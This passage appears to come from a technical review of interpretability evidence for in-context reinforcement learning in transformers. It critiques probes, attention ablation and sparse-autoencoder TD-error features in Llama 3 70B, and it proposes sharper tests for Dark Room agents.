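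Fang and Rajan found that straight-line distance explained the decoding better than value did. A network that keeps a map and computes angles would plausibly represent these distances. If so, the value probe succeeded because of the map, and its success is not evidence for a value-based algorithm.

A probe can also mislead because, with enough capacity, it can learn to compute a variable that the network never computed. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Their probes predicted parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, a recurrent language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that it kept in every sentence, so "walk" might always have tag 17. Grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so a probe can learn them only by memorising each word's tag.

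| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Difference ("selectivity") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probes look equally good on the real task, but the large one does almost as well on meaningless tags, so its real-task score shows little about how ELMo represents grammar. Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. Linear probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than those on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but those on the second were more selective.

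Researchers have criticised the details of control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that predicting fixed random tags is a rather trivial task that doesn't resemble language, and that the best model for it is a pure memoriser. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random tags dropped substantially when the probes read from a randomly initialised model, so the control score depends on the activations as well as the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) offers an alternative that measures how compactly the labels can be described given the activations, which penalises a probe that needs a lot of data or a complicated rule. Control tasks remain in use, for example in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025).

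The new encodings in the test mazes provide some of the same protection, because a probe can't do well on them by memorising which encoding goes with which cell. But neither new encodings nor random labels would have exposed the problem with value, because the activations did contain a variable that resembled value, and the probe read it. Only a comparison with a rival explanation, here the distance probe, could distinguish that variable from value.

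A probe can read exactly the right variable even when the network doesn't use it, as Mikulik and colleagues' untrained networks showed. The position and angle probes in the grids have the same limitation. To find out what affects the decision, researchers have to study how the output responds to the input, or change something inside the network.

### Attribution and blocked attention

Attribution methods estimate how much each part of the input contributed to an output, compared with a baseline input from which something is missing. In integrated gradients, a common method of this kind, the contribution of input number xᵢ with baseline bᵢ is

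(xᵢ − bᵢ) × the average of ∂f/∂xᵢ along the straight line from b to x,

where f is the output of interest, such as the score of the chosen action. If the baseline leaves a number unchanged, the first factor is zero and so is the contribution.

Fang and Rajan's baseline sets only the actions in the record to zero and leaves the states and rewards in place, so their attributions measure how much the remembered actions matter. A memory that is essential because it contains the reward could still get a low attribution.

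Attention ablation intervenes more directly. The researcher stops the query from attending to certain memory tokens and checks whether the predicted action gets worse. If a query attends to three tokens with weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, blocking the first raises the other two weights to 0.6 and 0.4. The prediction may then get worse because the query needed the first token, or because the mixture of the other two is unusual.

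Ablation tests whether a memory is necessary. To test whether a set of memories is sufficient, researchers can let the query attend only to those tokens and check whether the predictions stay good.

A lack of damage from ablation is hard to interpret here. Fang and Rajan blocked attention at one layer at a time, so the query could still read the same tokens in the other two layers. More importantly, memory tokens can also read each other, so by the time the query reads token A, that token may already contain information from token B. Blocking the query's access to B doesn't remove that information from A.

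### A tagged path through the tree

The network uses a different strategy on trees, which can't be laid out on a flat map the way a grid can. In Fang and Rajan's reconstruction, it tags the remembered transitions that lie on the path from the root to the reward. If a tagged transition leads out of the query state, the network repeats that move. Otherwise it moves to the parent node, one step closer to the root.

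Suppose root R has children A and B, A has children C and D, B has children E and F, and the reward is at D. The tagged moves are R to A and A to D. F and B have no tagged moves, so from F the network moves up to B and then to R, where it follows the tags to A and D.

The rule gives the shortest route from every starting point in any tree, because only one route without backtracking connects two nodes. That route climbs to the first ancestor shared by the starting point and the reward, then descends along the path from the root to the reward.

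The evidence for the tags is that a probe can decode from the memory tokens whether a transition lies on that path. Attention tests support the claim that the query uses the information in these tokens, and a further analysis with restricted attention supports the default of moving to the parent. If the model uses this strategy, the query should need few memories beyond those of its own state, because the relevant memories already encode whether to follow them.

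The layout of a tree makes action accuracy and probe accuracy misleading. A full binary tree with seven layers has 127 nodes. If the reward is at a leaf, the best action is to move to the parent at 120 of the other 126 nodes. A network that ignored the reward and always moved to the parent would therefore be right 95% of the time on queries drawn uniformly from these 126 nodes, but it would never reach the reward from the root. Return is much more informative, because an agent that guessed at all six forks would go directly to the reward in only one of 64 attempts on average. A probe that predicts whether a corridor is on the path could also be right 95% of the time by always answering "no", because only six of the 126 corridors are on it.

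It is less obvious how three layers could tag a path of six moves. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) studied a six-layer transformer that had learned to find paths in trees of 16 nodes. The network receives a shuffled list of edges, a goal and the root, and has to output the path. It reached 99.7% accuracy on 15,000 unseen trees.

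In that network, the first layer brings the two ends of each edge together at one position. Each later layer can then look up the edge that leads into the current node and copy that node's parent. Starting from the goal, the network climbs one level per layer, or five levels in all. The same method would climb only two or three levels in Fang and Rajan's network. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) shows that one layer can trace a path of any length from goal to root, but only by writing out a node at each step and reading it back. A network that has to output an action immediately can't do this.

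For goals more than five levels away, Brinkmann and colleagues' network also climbs from other nodes in parallel. It stores the partial paths at "register tokens", positions whose original content is no longer needed, and later joins the paths. Fang and Rajan's network might do something similar.

If the record is a continuous walk that starts at the root, the transformer could also tag the path to the reward by a simpler method, which is to count how often the walk crosses each corridor in each direction before the first reward. The walk crosses each corridor on the direct path once more outward than back, and every other corridor equally often in both directions, because it has to return from each dead end. This method doesn't require linking any transitions together. Shuffling the transitions would remove the cue but leave the connections intact, so it would help to tell the two methods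 apart.

### Work stored before it is needed

The path from the root to the reward doesn't depend on where the agent is, so the network can compute the tags at the memory tokens once and use them for any query. Fang and Rajan describe this as caching intermediate computations in memory. They claim the context becomes more than a list of past events, because the network's activations at the memory tokens also hold results derived from those events.

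*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two explanations for finding useful information about the future at an earlier position in a transformer. In "pre-caching", the network computes something that doesn't help with the current prediction but will help with later ones. In the "breadcrumbs" explanation, what helps with the current prediction also happens to help with later ones.

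To separate these, Wu and colleagues blocked the part of the training signal that rewards a position for helping later positions. They called this myopic training. In one artificial task, the network sometimes had to output

sin(10x₁) + sin(10x₂) + … + sin(10x₁₀),

where the x's are the ten previous inputs. A two-layer network can do this easily if each position computes its own sine in advance, and it would struggle to compute all ten at the last moment. Even when the sum was needed at only 1% of positions, the normally trained network had a scaled error of 0.096 and the myopic one 1.10. Always answering zero gives 1.26.

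Wu and colleagues also showed one way to make sure that a probe isn't doing the computation itself. They used a linear probe to look for sin(10x), which has almost no linear relationship with x for the inputs in their task. The probe couldn't have computed the sine, so its success after the first layer meant that the network had computed it.

The result was weaker in language models. Myopic training reduced the performance of small models such as GPT-2 only slightly, which favours the breadcrumbs explanation, but the reduction grew with model size. In Gemma 2, a newer language model, *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) found that pre-cached features contributed less to predicting later tokens than features useful for the immediate prediction did. The result also seems to depend on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025)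 found that for text generated from a formal grammar, the computation before an output was informative mainly about the next few tokens, while in longer path-finding tasks it also stayed comparatively informative about later steps.

The breadcrumbs explanation hardly applies to the maze network, because the network makes no predictions at its memory tokens. Training adjusts the computation there only to improve the output at the query, so it would be surprising if the network did not use those positions to prepare for it. What it prepares is more interesting, and affects whether "not model-based" is the right description.

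### Planning in advance

A typical planner considers what would happen after each possible action. To choose a move at the root, it might follow remembered transitions towards the reward, which would require retrieving the states in between. Fang and Rajan used attribution and attention ablation to look for signs of such retrieval at decision time, and concluded that the network doesn't depend on it. This is the core of their argument that the network doesn't use model-based planning.

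The argument holds only if the network plans after the query arrives. The tags suggest that a network could instead work out the path beforehand, store it, and then retrieve only the next move. Blocking the query's access to the intermediate memories would then have little effect on performance, even though the network had used those memories to build the plan. The experiment therefore can't distinguish a network that never plans from one that finished planning before the query arrived.

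Reinforcement learning has had algorithms of this kind for decades. Sutton (1990), in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, presented Dyna, a class of agents that learn a model of the world and then learn from both the world and that model, alternating between them. In the version called Dyna-Q, the agent applies the Q-learning update to imagined transitions from the model as well as real ones. To act, it can take the action with the highest stored Q-value. Someone who examined only that step would think the agent was model-free. Researchers usually call the work done between decisions background planning, as opposed to decision-time planning.

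The tree strategy divides the work in the same way. At the query, the network behaves like a model-free agent that looks up a stored action. But to place the right tags, it must use information about how the states connect, or at least about how the agent moved between them. If it does this by linking transitions backwards from the reward, "planning done in advance" seems a fair description, though the planning is very easy because each node in a tree has only one parent, which leaves no alternatives to compare on the way back. If the network only counts crossings, the description fits much less well, because the network never works out where any sequence of moves would lead.

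The conclusion that the network fits neither textbook category holds up better for the grid strategy. The network learns where the states are, and in that sense could be said to have a model. But it computes a direction from two positions, without using a sequence of future states either at decision time or earlier. However, this strategy works only in open spaces.

Fang and Rajan's results are good evidence against a value-based learner and against a planner that retrieves the route when it has to act, but weaker evidence against model-based methods in general. The labels also matter less than they seem to, since one network can fit more than one algorithmic description. "Tags the path and otherwise climbs" is a more useful description than "neither model-free nor model-based" because it lets us predict much more about what the network will do in a new tree.

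Changing the stored information would test the tags more directly than probes or blocked attention do. Brinkmann and colleagues did this with their register tokens, replacing the activations there with activations from another tree. The replacement had no effect when the goal was up to four levels away and hardly any at five, but it had a significant effect on longer paths. We would expect this if the network needs the stored partial paths only when it can't climb far enough up the tree from the goal. The corresponding experiment in the maze network would be to move a tag to a different branch and check whether the agent follows it.

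It is also unclear how typical the analysed networks are. Fang and Rajan trained five models from different random seeds at each of two dropout settings (dropout switches off random parts of a network during training), and their main analysis covers the best model for each kind of maze. Even if the other models scored similarly, they might use different strategies, since random starting weights alone can determine which circuit forms, as in Gibson and colleagues' experiments.

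## Signals resembling prediction errors in Llama 3 70B

Wang and colleagues identified a TD update in the weights of a network they had trained to predict values, and Fang and Rajan analysed a network that had seen only mazes. Llama 3 70B, by contrast, is a general language model from 2024 with 70 billion weights, trained to predict the next piece of text. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2025) reported that Llama can learn simple tasks from rewards in its prompt and that its activations contain a signal resembling the TD error. They concluded that language models "implement TD learning to solve RL problems in-context".

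That is a claim about internal steps, and the evidence for it comes from fits to Llama's choices, correlations with its activations, and interventions on those activations. Demircan and colleagues posted the work as a preprint in October 2024. The published version keeps the main figures and adds a significance test, another rival model, a larger grid and two more language models.

### A two-step task without rare transitions

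Each episode of the Two-Step Task begins with a choice between Left and Right. One leads to a state called Apple and the other to a state called Orange, and this first choice earns no points. A second choice between Left and Right ends the episode and earns some number of points. The prompt describes past episodes in plain sentences, for example that Llama picked left, saw an apple, picked right and got 9 points. There are only four paths, and each always earns the same number of points.

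Demircan and colleagues ran the task 100 times, with 30 episodes in each run. They used a random policy for the first 7 episodes to make exploration easier, then sampled each choice from Llama's probabilities. Llama 3 70B earned significantly more than chance and often found the best path, while the 8-billion-parameter version stayed near chance.

Much of the exploration happened in the seven random episodes, before Llama made its first choice. The probability that these episodes include the best of the four paths is 1 − (3/4)⁷, or about 87%, so in most runs the best outcome was already in the context. The task therefore mainly tests whether Llama can use that outcome.

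The name comes from the task that Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues gave their recurrent agents in 2016. In that task, choices after rare transitions help distinguish a planner from a model-free learner. Demircan and colleagues made all transitions deterministic, which removed this evidence.

### What the behavioural fits compare

Demircan and colleagues compared how well candidate algorithms describe Llama's choices by computing a negative log-likelihood for each algorithm. They took the probability the algorithm gave to each action Llama chose and added up the negative logarithms, so a lower total means a better fit.

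| Candidate | What it assumes | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Future rewards count (γ = 0.99) | 2,729 |
| Reward-only learner | Only the immediate reward counts (γ = 0) | 2,864 |
| Repetition | Llama repeats its most frequent past action | 5,745 |

A first choice never earns points, so the reward-only learner (γ = 0) keeps the same value for both first actions and can only predict that they are equally likely. At the final choice there is no next state, so the two learners update in the same way. Q-learning's advantage must therefore come mostly from the first choices, and any method that links a first choice to the points at the end would share it.

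The advantage is also small for each choice. If the two models predict final choices equally well, the 135-point difference between them comes from the 2,300 first choices that Llama made itself. Q-learning then gave the chosen action an average probability (geometric mean) of about 0.53, compared with 0.50 for the reward-only learner. A paired t-test in the published version shows that the difference is unlikely to be luck (t(99) = −3.40, p = 0.001). The same test implies that the difference averaged 1.35 points per run with a standard deviation of about 4, so the reward-only learner probably fitted better in around a third of the runs.

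The repetition model did worse than a coin flip, which would score 4,159 if the fits cover all 6,000 choices and less if they cover fewer. A model with an adjustable strength of preference could match the coin flip by setting that strength to zero, so this model's strength was presumably fixed. Outperforming this model doesn't rule out a weaker tendency to repeat choices, and Demircan and colleagues suggest adding one to the Q-learning model.

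A reviewer proposed a more serious alternative to Q-learning, which the published version calls the Look-up model. It finds the highest-reward episode so far and favours the action the agent took in the current state during that episode. This is close to Marks's rule of returning to where the reward was. Q-learning fitted Llama's choices better than the Look-up model did.

None of the candidates was a planner. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) uses two other baselines for two-step choices. One is a model-free learner that updates the final action's value and immediately passes part of the new value back to the first action. The other mixes model-free values with a one-step look-ahead through the known transitions. Suppose all values start at 0, the learning rate is 0.1, and in each of the first two episodes the agent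 goes Left, then Right, and earns 9 points.

| Method | Value of the first Left after one episode | After two |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-only learner | 0 | 0 |
| One-step Q-learning | 0 | 0.09 |
| Model-free learner with immediate pass-back | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| One-step look-ahead | 0.90 | 1.71 |

Every method except the reward-only learner comes to prefer Left, but at different speeds. Fitting all of them would show which speed matches Llama's. A sudden change in the transitions would make the methods easier to tell apart, because a planner that sees Left lead to Orange can revise its first choice at once, whereas a Q-learner must relearn the value of Left. Demircan and colleagues collected runs with such a change, but used them to search for features.

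### Searching 80 blocks for a matching feature

Llama has 80 blocks, each of which adds something to a running vector of 8,192 numbers called the residual stream. A single number in that vector often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder tries to untangle them by rewriting the vector h as a combination of a few active features:

z = ReLU(Wh + b), reconstruction h̃ = Dz + c.

Each entry of z is the activity of one feature, and the matching column of D is the direction that the feature adds to the reconstruction. Training adjusts W, D, b and c to minimise

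‖h − h̃‖² + β · (sum of z)².

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction and the second rewards low activity. If a feature has direction (0.6, 0.8) and activity 5, it contributes (3, 4) to the vector. Setting the activity to 0 removes exactly that contribution.

Demircan and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder for each block, with 16,384 features and β = 0.00001. They used 18,000 vectors recorded at the word "pick", just before each action. The vectors came from the standard task and from two variants in which the rewards or the transitions changed midway, included because such changes produce large TD errors. In each block, at most a few dozen features varied.

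The researchers then correlated every feature with the TD errors of their fitted Q-learner. The best match, a feature in block 34, had a correlation of 0.58, so its activity accounts for about a third of the variation in the TD error. In plots of individual runs, that activity jumped when rewards or transitions changed unexpectedly.

Picking the best of many features exaggerates the correlation, but luck alone is unlikely to explain a correlation of 0.58. If 20 features vary in each block, there are 1,600 candidates. If all of them were unrelated, the best would have a correlation of about 0.05 over 6,000 independent choices, and only about 0.35 if each run counted as a single observation.

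Demircan and colleagues also averaged the TD error over the last four transitions before comparing it with the activations, and they chose four partly because it gave a good fit. Some of the match may therefore come from choosing the window to fit the activations. Researchers could measure how much by choosing the feature and the averaging window on half of the runs, then reporting the correlation on the other half.

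However, testing on a held-out half of the runs would not remove patterns that recur in every run. Rewards become less surprising as a run goes on, and first choices differ from final ones throughout. A feature that tracks the episode number or marks the final choice could therefore correlate with the TD error in all 100 runs without representing it.

Neuroscientists have had the same problem. In *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018) simulated neurons whose firing rates drifted at random and compared them with action values from unrelated simulated learners. The standard analysis classified 42% of these neurons as representing action values, along with 23% of real neurons recorded in the auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats. Both the firing rates and the action values changed slowly, which violated the statistical test's assumption that trials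 were independent.

They proposed comparing each neuron's activity with values from other sessions as well as its own. A neuron that really encodes values should match those from its own session better. When they applied this test to recordings from the rat basal ganglia, the share of neurons that appeared to encode values fell from 32% to 3.6%. The test also misses some real value neurons. It detected 29% of the simulated neurons that encoded values, compared with 42% for the standard analysis. *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values* takes the other side of the dispute in its title, but acknowledges that slow fluctuations make a genuine correlation hard to demonstrate.

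The same check would be easy in Llama with 100 runs. Researchers could compare the block-34 feature in each run with TD errors from the other 99, and see how much of the 0.58 depends on using TD errors from the same run.

### Reward, surprise and prediction error

Even a correlation specific to the right run might reflect reward rather than TD error. Under plain Q-learning with a learning rate of 0.1 and values that start at 0, an outcome with reward r has a TD error of r × 0.9ⁿ after n earlier visits. After five visits to each outcome, the error is still 5.3 for a reward of 9 points and 1.8 for a reward of 3. A feature that copied the reward would therefore correlate strongly with the TD error as long as the agent had visited outcomes about equally often.

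Surprise is another possible explanation for the signals, because most large TD errors come from unexpected events. The variables can be told apart in the following cases, where the agent expects 6 points in Orange and 9 in Apple, Left normally leads to Orange, and γ is 1.

| Event | Reward | TD error | Unexpected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orange pays 6 | 6 | 0 | No |
| Orange pays 9 | 9 | +3 | Yes |
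| Orange pays 3 | 3 | −3 | Yes |
| Left leads to Apple | 0 | +3 | Yes |
| Left leads to a different state, also worth 6 | 0 | 0 | Yes |

A reward signal is high in the top row, where the TD error is zero. A surprise signal responds equally to outcomes that are better or worse than expected, and it also responds to the harmless detour in the bottom row.

Demircan and colleagues tested part of this. They compared features with the reward-only learner's values and errors, and their changes to rewards and transitions produced events like those in the middle rows. But they did not report a comparison with a measure of surprise for the Two-Step Task. Fitting the feature to reward, surprise and TD error together would show whether TD error explains anything the other two don't. The three would be easiest to tell apart in events like those in the top and bottom rows.

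### Switching the feature off

Correlations can't show that Llama uses the feature, so Demircan and colleagues intervened. Before each choice, they replaced the activations in block 34 with the autoencoder's reconstruction and set the TD feature to zero. Llama earned significantly less, and its choices became less like a Q-learner's. These results are not fully independent, since nearly any damage that makes Llama choose well less often will also make its choices less like a competent learner's.

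As a control, the researchers switched off the feature in the same block that was least correlated with the TD error. This did not make Llama's choices any less likely under the Q-learning model. Because the control runs also went through the autoencoder, reconstruction errors probably don't explain the damage.

The least correlated feature is a weak control because it might rarely be active, or might contribute so little to the residual stream that removing it hardly changes anything. A stricter control would use features that are as active as the TD feature and contribute as much, including some that track reward or surprise. If removing those did equal damage, the effect would not be specific to the TD feature.

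Setting the feature to zero may not be neutral either. The ReLU prevents its activity from going below zero, so a single feature could represent negative TD errors only if its activity were positive when the error was 0. Suppose its activity is 5 when the error is 0, 8 when the error is +3 and 2 when the error is −3. Setting it to 0 would then signal an error of −5 before every choice. Fixing it at its average level instead would remove the information about the error without sending a constant false signal.

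A stronger intervention by Demircan and colleagues raises the same worry more clearly. They scaled the feature by −10 (the preprint describes this as clamping) and found weaker correlations with Q-values and TD errors in later blocks. This scaling turns an activity of 5 into −50, a value the autoencoder can never produce. Later blocks may then receive activations unlike any in training, and many unrelated computations could fail. Researchers could check for this by measuring how much the intervention harms performance on an unrelated task. They could also insert values the feature takes in other real runs, which would keep it within its normal range.

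A loss of reward shows only that something in the feature matters for the task. A TD update should have a more specific effect. If researchers raise the error signal by 3 after one visit to Orange and Left, a learner with a learning rate of 0.1 should raise its estimate for that action by 0.3 and leave the estimate for Right unchanged. Lowering the signal should lower the estimate for Left. This pattern would rule out random damage, but the feature could still be a reward signal, because adding 3 points to the reward also adds 3 to the error. Researchers would therefore have to combine the intervention with the events in the earlier table. More formal causal tests could also check the intermediate steps.

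### Predicting a Q-learner on a grid

In the second task, Llama predicted the actions of other agents instead of acting itself. Demircan and colleagues trained 50 Q-learning agents to walk from a fixed start to a fixed goal on a 5 by 5 grid. A step onto the goal earned +1 and every other step earned −1. Llama's predictions improved as it read more of an agent's history.

A language model could improve in this way by learning the sequence of actions and ignoring the rewards. The researchers therefore kept the actions the same but replaced each reward with a random +1 or −1. Llama predicted the actions better with the true rewards. Random rewards might also be confusing to read, so the researchers tested prompts with no rewards. Without them, Llama predicted equally well while the agent was exploring but later did worse, by at most about 7 percentage points. The rewards therefore helped, although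 much of the improvement did not depend on them.

Swapping the signs of all the rewards reduced performance less than removing them. The swap would reverse the task for an agent that maximises reward, because it would reward every ordinary step and penalise reaching the goal. But it would matter little to a model that used rewards only to locate the goal, which would still be the one place with a different number. Rewards may therefore help partly by marking the goal's location.

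Features in this task matched the agents' Q-values better than they matched the values of the reward-only learner or of a Q-learner trained on the random rewards. The comparison with random rewards is useful because the actions are the same in both cases. Demircan and colleagues then zeroed four features from block 40 or later, each with a correlation of at least 0.75 with the TD error. Llama's predictions became significantly worse, while removing the least correlated features in the same blocks had very little effect. Zeroing the features alone also lowered correlations with Q-values and TD errors, so this drop does not depend on the extreme scaling.

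But on this grid, as in Fang and Rajan's grid mazes, value is nearly equivalent to distance from the goal. With γ = 0.99, the best action from a square d steps away has a final Q-value close to 2 − d: 1 at one step, −0.01 at two and −1.01 at three. The prompt also gives each square's coordinates, so Llama could learn where the goal is and predict a move towards it. Comparing the features with distance would therefore be informative here too.

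A signal can also correlate with value when it represents only the probability of choosing an action. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated a learner that adjusted its probability of choosing each action directly, without computing values. Neurons that encoded this probability were still classified as action-value neurons 38% of the time. On the grid task, Llama outputs the probability of the agent's next action, so features that represent only this probability could correlate with the Q-values that determine it.

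The published version tests one rival explanation, that Llama replays the best episode. On the 5 by 5 grid, the Look-up model, which does this, made predictions very similar to Llama's, so Demircan and colleagues moved to a 7 by 7 grid with a random start in each episode. The Look-up model fell to around chance, but Llama still learned to predict the agent. Llama's probabilities also matched those of the Q-learner in states that the agent had visited only in the middle of earlier paths. This is good evidence against replay. It doesn't favour TD learning over a planner or a rule that compares coordinates, because both of these can also cope with a new starting square.

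### Learning a graph without rewards

The third task contained no rewards. Llama read a list of 401 everyday words such as "cake" and "horse" and predicted each next word. The words came from a random walk on a hidden graph of 15 nodes, arranged in three communities of five. Each node had four neighbours, so no predictor could be right more than 25% of the time on average. Llama's accuracy was 24.3%.

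TD learning can also be used without rewards, to build what researchers call a successor representation. This is a table M whose entry M(s, s′) is the discounted number of future visits to s′ that an agent in s should expect. Its TD error has one entry for each state:

δ = 1ₛ + γM(s′, ·) − M(s, ·),

where s′ is now the state that followed and 1ₛ is a list with a 1 at the current state and 0 elsewhere. A simpler learner would just count how often each word follows each other word.

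Demircan and colleagues found that Llama's features correlated more strongly with the successor representation (up to 0.62) than with the table of transition frequencies (up to 0.49). Features also correlated more strongly with the successor representation's TD error (up to 0.60) than with a measure of surprise based on transition frequencies (up to 0.18). The Two-Step Task lacks this direct comparison with surprise. When the researchers removed the best-matching TD feature, in block 64, accuracy fell to 18.9%, still well above the 6.7% of random guessing. Features in later blocks then correlated less with the successor representation, but the correlations with the TD error soon recovered.

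A network can hold a successor representation without having used TD learning to get it. If T is the table of transition probabilities, then

M = I + γT + γ²T² + …,

so a learner that counts transitions can compute M from the counts. An even simpler process gives something similar. In this graph, every node has the same number of neighbours and every link works in both directions, so a long random walk looks statistically the same forwards and backwards. A fading memory of the words just read, in which each step back counts 1% less, would therefore have the same average as the row of M for the current word. Language models have obvious uses for a memory of recent words. Comparing the features with such a memory would test this explanation, and a graph with one-way links would separate past visits from future ones.

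### How far to trust the features

Several later studies have questioned what sparse autoencoders find. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of the four autoencoder designs they tested recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, while explaining about 71% of the variation in the activations. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the units a network uses.

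They then trained autoencoders on language models with part of each autoencoder held at or near random values. If the usual tests detect meaningful features, these autoencoders should fail them. They came close to fully trained ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and did as well on targeted edits to the model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72). *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports a related failure for automatic measures of interpretability. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that autoencoders can behave alike without finding the same features.

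The result on edits matters most for Llama because it shows that an intervention can succeed through a feature that training did little to shape. The artificial tests apply less directly. Korznikov and colleagues used 32 times as many features as dimensions, and they note that recovery is easier with about twice as many, the ratio Demircan and colleagues used in the Two-Step Task and on the grid. A narrow autoencoder trained on one task may also find that task's main variables more easily than one trained on general text. But Demircan and colleagues had only 18,000 vectors, and they acknowledge that their autoencoders suit only the tasks they were trained on.

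Another concern, raised in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2026), is that autoencoders often recover only concepts that are noisy, very local or specific to a single token (a word or part of a word). Demircan and colleagues reduced this risk by always recording at the word "pick", so the current word can't explain why a feature varies. The words just before it still can, because they include the points and the name of the fruit.

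Two checks that take little compute would show how much the block-34 result depends on the autoencoder. Researchers could retrain it from several random starts and see whether a similar feature, with a similar effect, appears each time. They could also run the same search on the features of a partly random autoencoder. If the best-matching feature there also reached 0.55, and removing it did as much damage, the experiment would still show that Llama's activations contain task-relevant information, but not that this information comes in a separate TD feature. Random-label controls for probes, such as Hewitt and Liang's, guard against a similar mistake.

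### Other language models

The published version repeats most of the analyses with Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 2.5 72B. Neither did the Two-Step Task as well as Llama, and the Q-learning model described their choices less accurately than Llama's. Yet both had features that correlated with TD errors and Q-values much as Llama's did. These models may compute TD errors but fail to use them well, or such correlations may appear in any model that reads the prompt, whether or not it learns. The 8-billion-weight Llama, which stayed near chance, would be a good test. If its features matched the TD error equally well, the match would be weak evidence of learning. The replications don't show what happens when the features are switched off, so the causal evidence still comes from Llama 3 70B alone.

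In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) found comparable signals in several newer models as they solved problems, mostly in mathematics. The value of a partial answer is the probability that the model will finish it correctly, and the TD error is the change in that value from one paragraph to the next. Probes could predict both from fewer than 1% of the neurons in a layer. In one model, switching off the top 1% of "value neurons" in a single early layer reduced accuracy from 75.2% to an average of 20.3%, while switching off random neurons made almost no difference.

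Xu and colleagues used more demanding controls than Demircan and colleagues, including neurons with large weights (71.6%) and neurons that a standard pruning method ranks as important (65.8%). They still call the interventions preliminary, partly because the chosen neurons may overlap with those that have unusually large activations. Question length alone also predicted success, scoring 0.62 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.67 for the value neurons. The study isn't about in-context reinforcement learning, since the prompt contains no rewards and the model has no earlier attempts to learn from.

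Researchers still disagree about whether newer models learn from rewards in their prompts. *Reward Is Enough* (2025) calls language models in-context reinforcement learners in its subtitle, while *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* argues that they mostly learn by imitating past attempts. If every past attempt is poor, a model that imitates should repeat the best of them, whereas one that learns from reward should sometimes try something new.

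Llama's results can't show whether it explores well, because the random policy supplied most of the exploration. *When Greedy Wins* found that language models trained to imitate UCB could stop exploring too early, so a model may use the rewards in its context well and still explore poorly. An experimenter could test a current model on the Two-Step Task without the seven random episodes and count how many of the four paths it tries before settling on one.

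## Tests that separate a learned algorithm from memory and shortcuts

Removing the random episodes would show whether a language model explores, but not what it does with the rewards it finds. As the table shows, good results in the other cases also don't establish that the model learned a particular algorithm.

| Case | Training objective | Held out | Behavioural evidence | Internal evidence | Strongest surviving alternative |
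|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laskin and colleagues, Dark Room | Predict a source agent's actions | Goals | Improves over a few episodes | Attention maps | Return to the rewarded square |
| Petrov and colleagues, bandits | Maximise reward | New bandits, some with extreme payouts | Choices close to the Gittins index | None | Another rule that agrees on common histories |
| Gibson and colleagues, Markov chains | Predict the next state | New chains | Estimates new chains well after training on many | Circuits, swapped task vectors | Memorising that would begin with longer training |
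| Polubarov and colleagues, Vintix II | Predict a demonstrator's actions | Mostly parameters, surroundings and goals | Strong on new parameters, weak on new goals | None | A starting policy that already works |
| Wang and colleagues, TD | Predict values | Every task newly generated | Predictions close to batch TD | Weights match a derivation | With one layer, regression on immediate reward; with more, no close rival |
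| Fang and Rajan, mazes | Predict the best action | State encodings, rewards, a full binary tree | Near-maximal return after one reward | Probes, blocked attention | Planning finished before the query |
| Demircan and colleagues, Llama | Predict text | No controlled split | Q-learning fits better than a reward-only learner | A correlated feature, switched off | A signal of reward or surprise |

No row combines an agent that chooses its own actions, a demanding held-out test and an intervention on one well-defined internal variable.

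### Predictions for a Dark Room agent

Dark Room is a good place to design better tests, because simple agents make definite predictions there. Suppose a transformer trains in the usual 9 by 9 room on 65 of the 81 goal squares, and its context holds the last four episodes, or 80 steps. To predict anything, each of the five explanations has to become a specific agent:

- The fixed policy follows the same search route whatever rewards it receives.
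- The task-recognising agent settles on the first training goal that a reward points to and ignores later results.
- The shortcut agent walks to the square of the latest positive reward in its context, and wanders if there is none.
- The Bayesian agent assumes a single goal that always pays and never moves, on any square where the task family could place it.
- The Q-learner estimates the value of each move from each square, starting from zero. It usually takes the best move and occasionally tries another.

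The ordinary test, with one of the 16 held-out goals, already counts against strict task recognition. The next table gives predictions for harder tests, where g is the first goal and h is another square.

| Change | Fixed policy | Task recognition | Shortcut | Bayesian inference | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards in the record move from g to h | No change | Goes to h | Goes to h | Goes to h | Goes to h |
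| The goal moves from g to h | No change | Returns to g | Returns to g | No prediction | Mostly returns to g |
| The same, and g now costs 1 per step | No change | Returns to g | Returns to g | No prediction | Leaves g |
| g pays 8 times in 10, then h pays 2 in 10 | No change | Goes to g | Goes to h | No prediction | Goes to g |
| h pays 2 times in 10, then g pays 8 in 10 | No change | Goes to h | Goes to g | No prediction | Goes to g |
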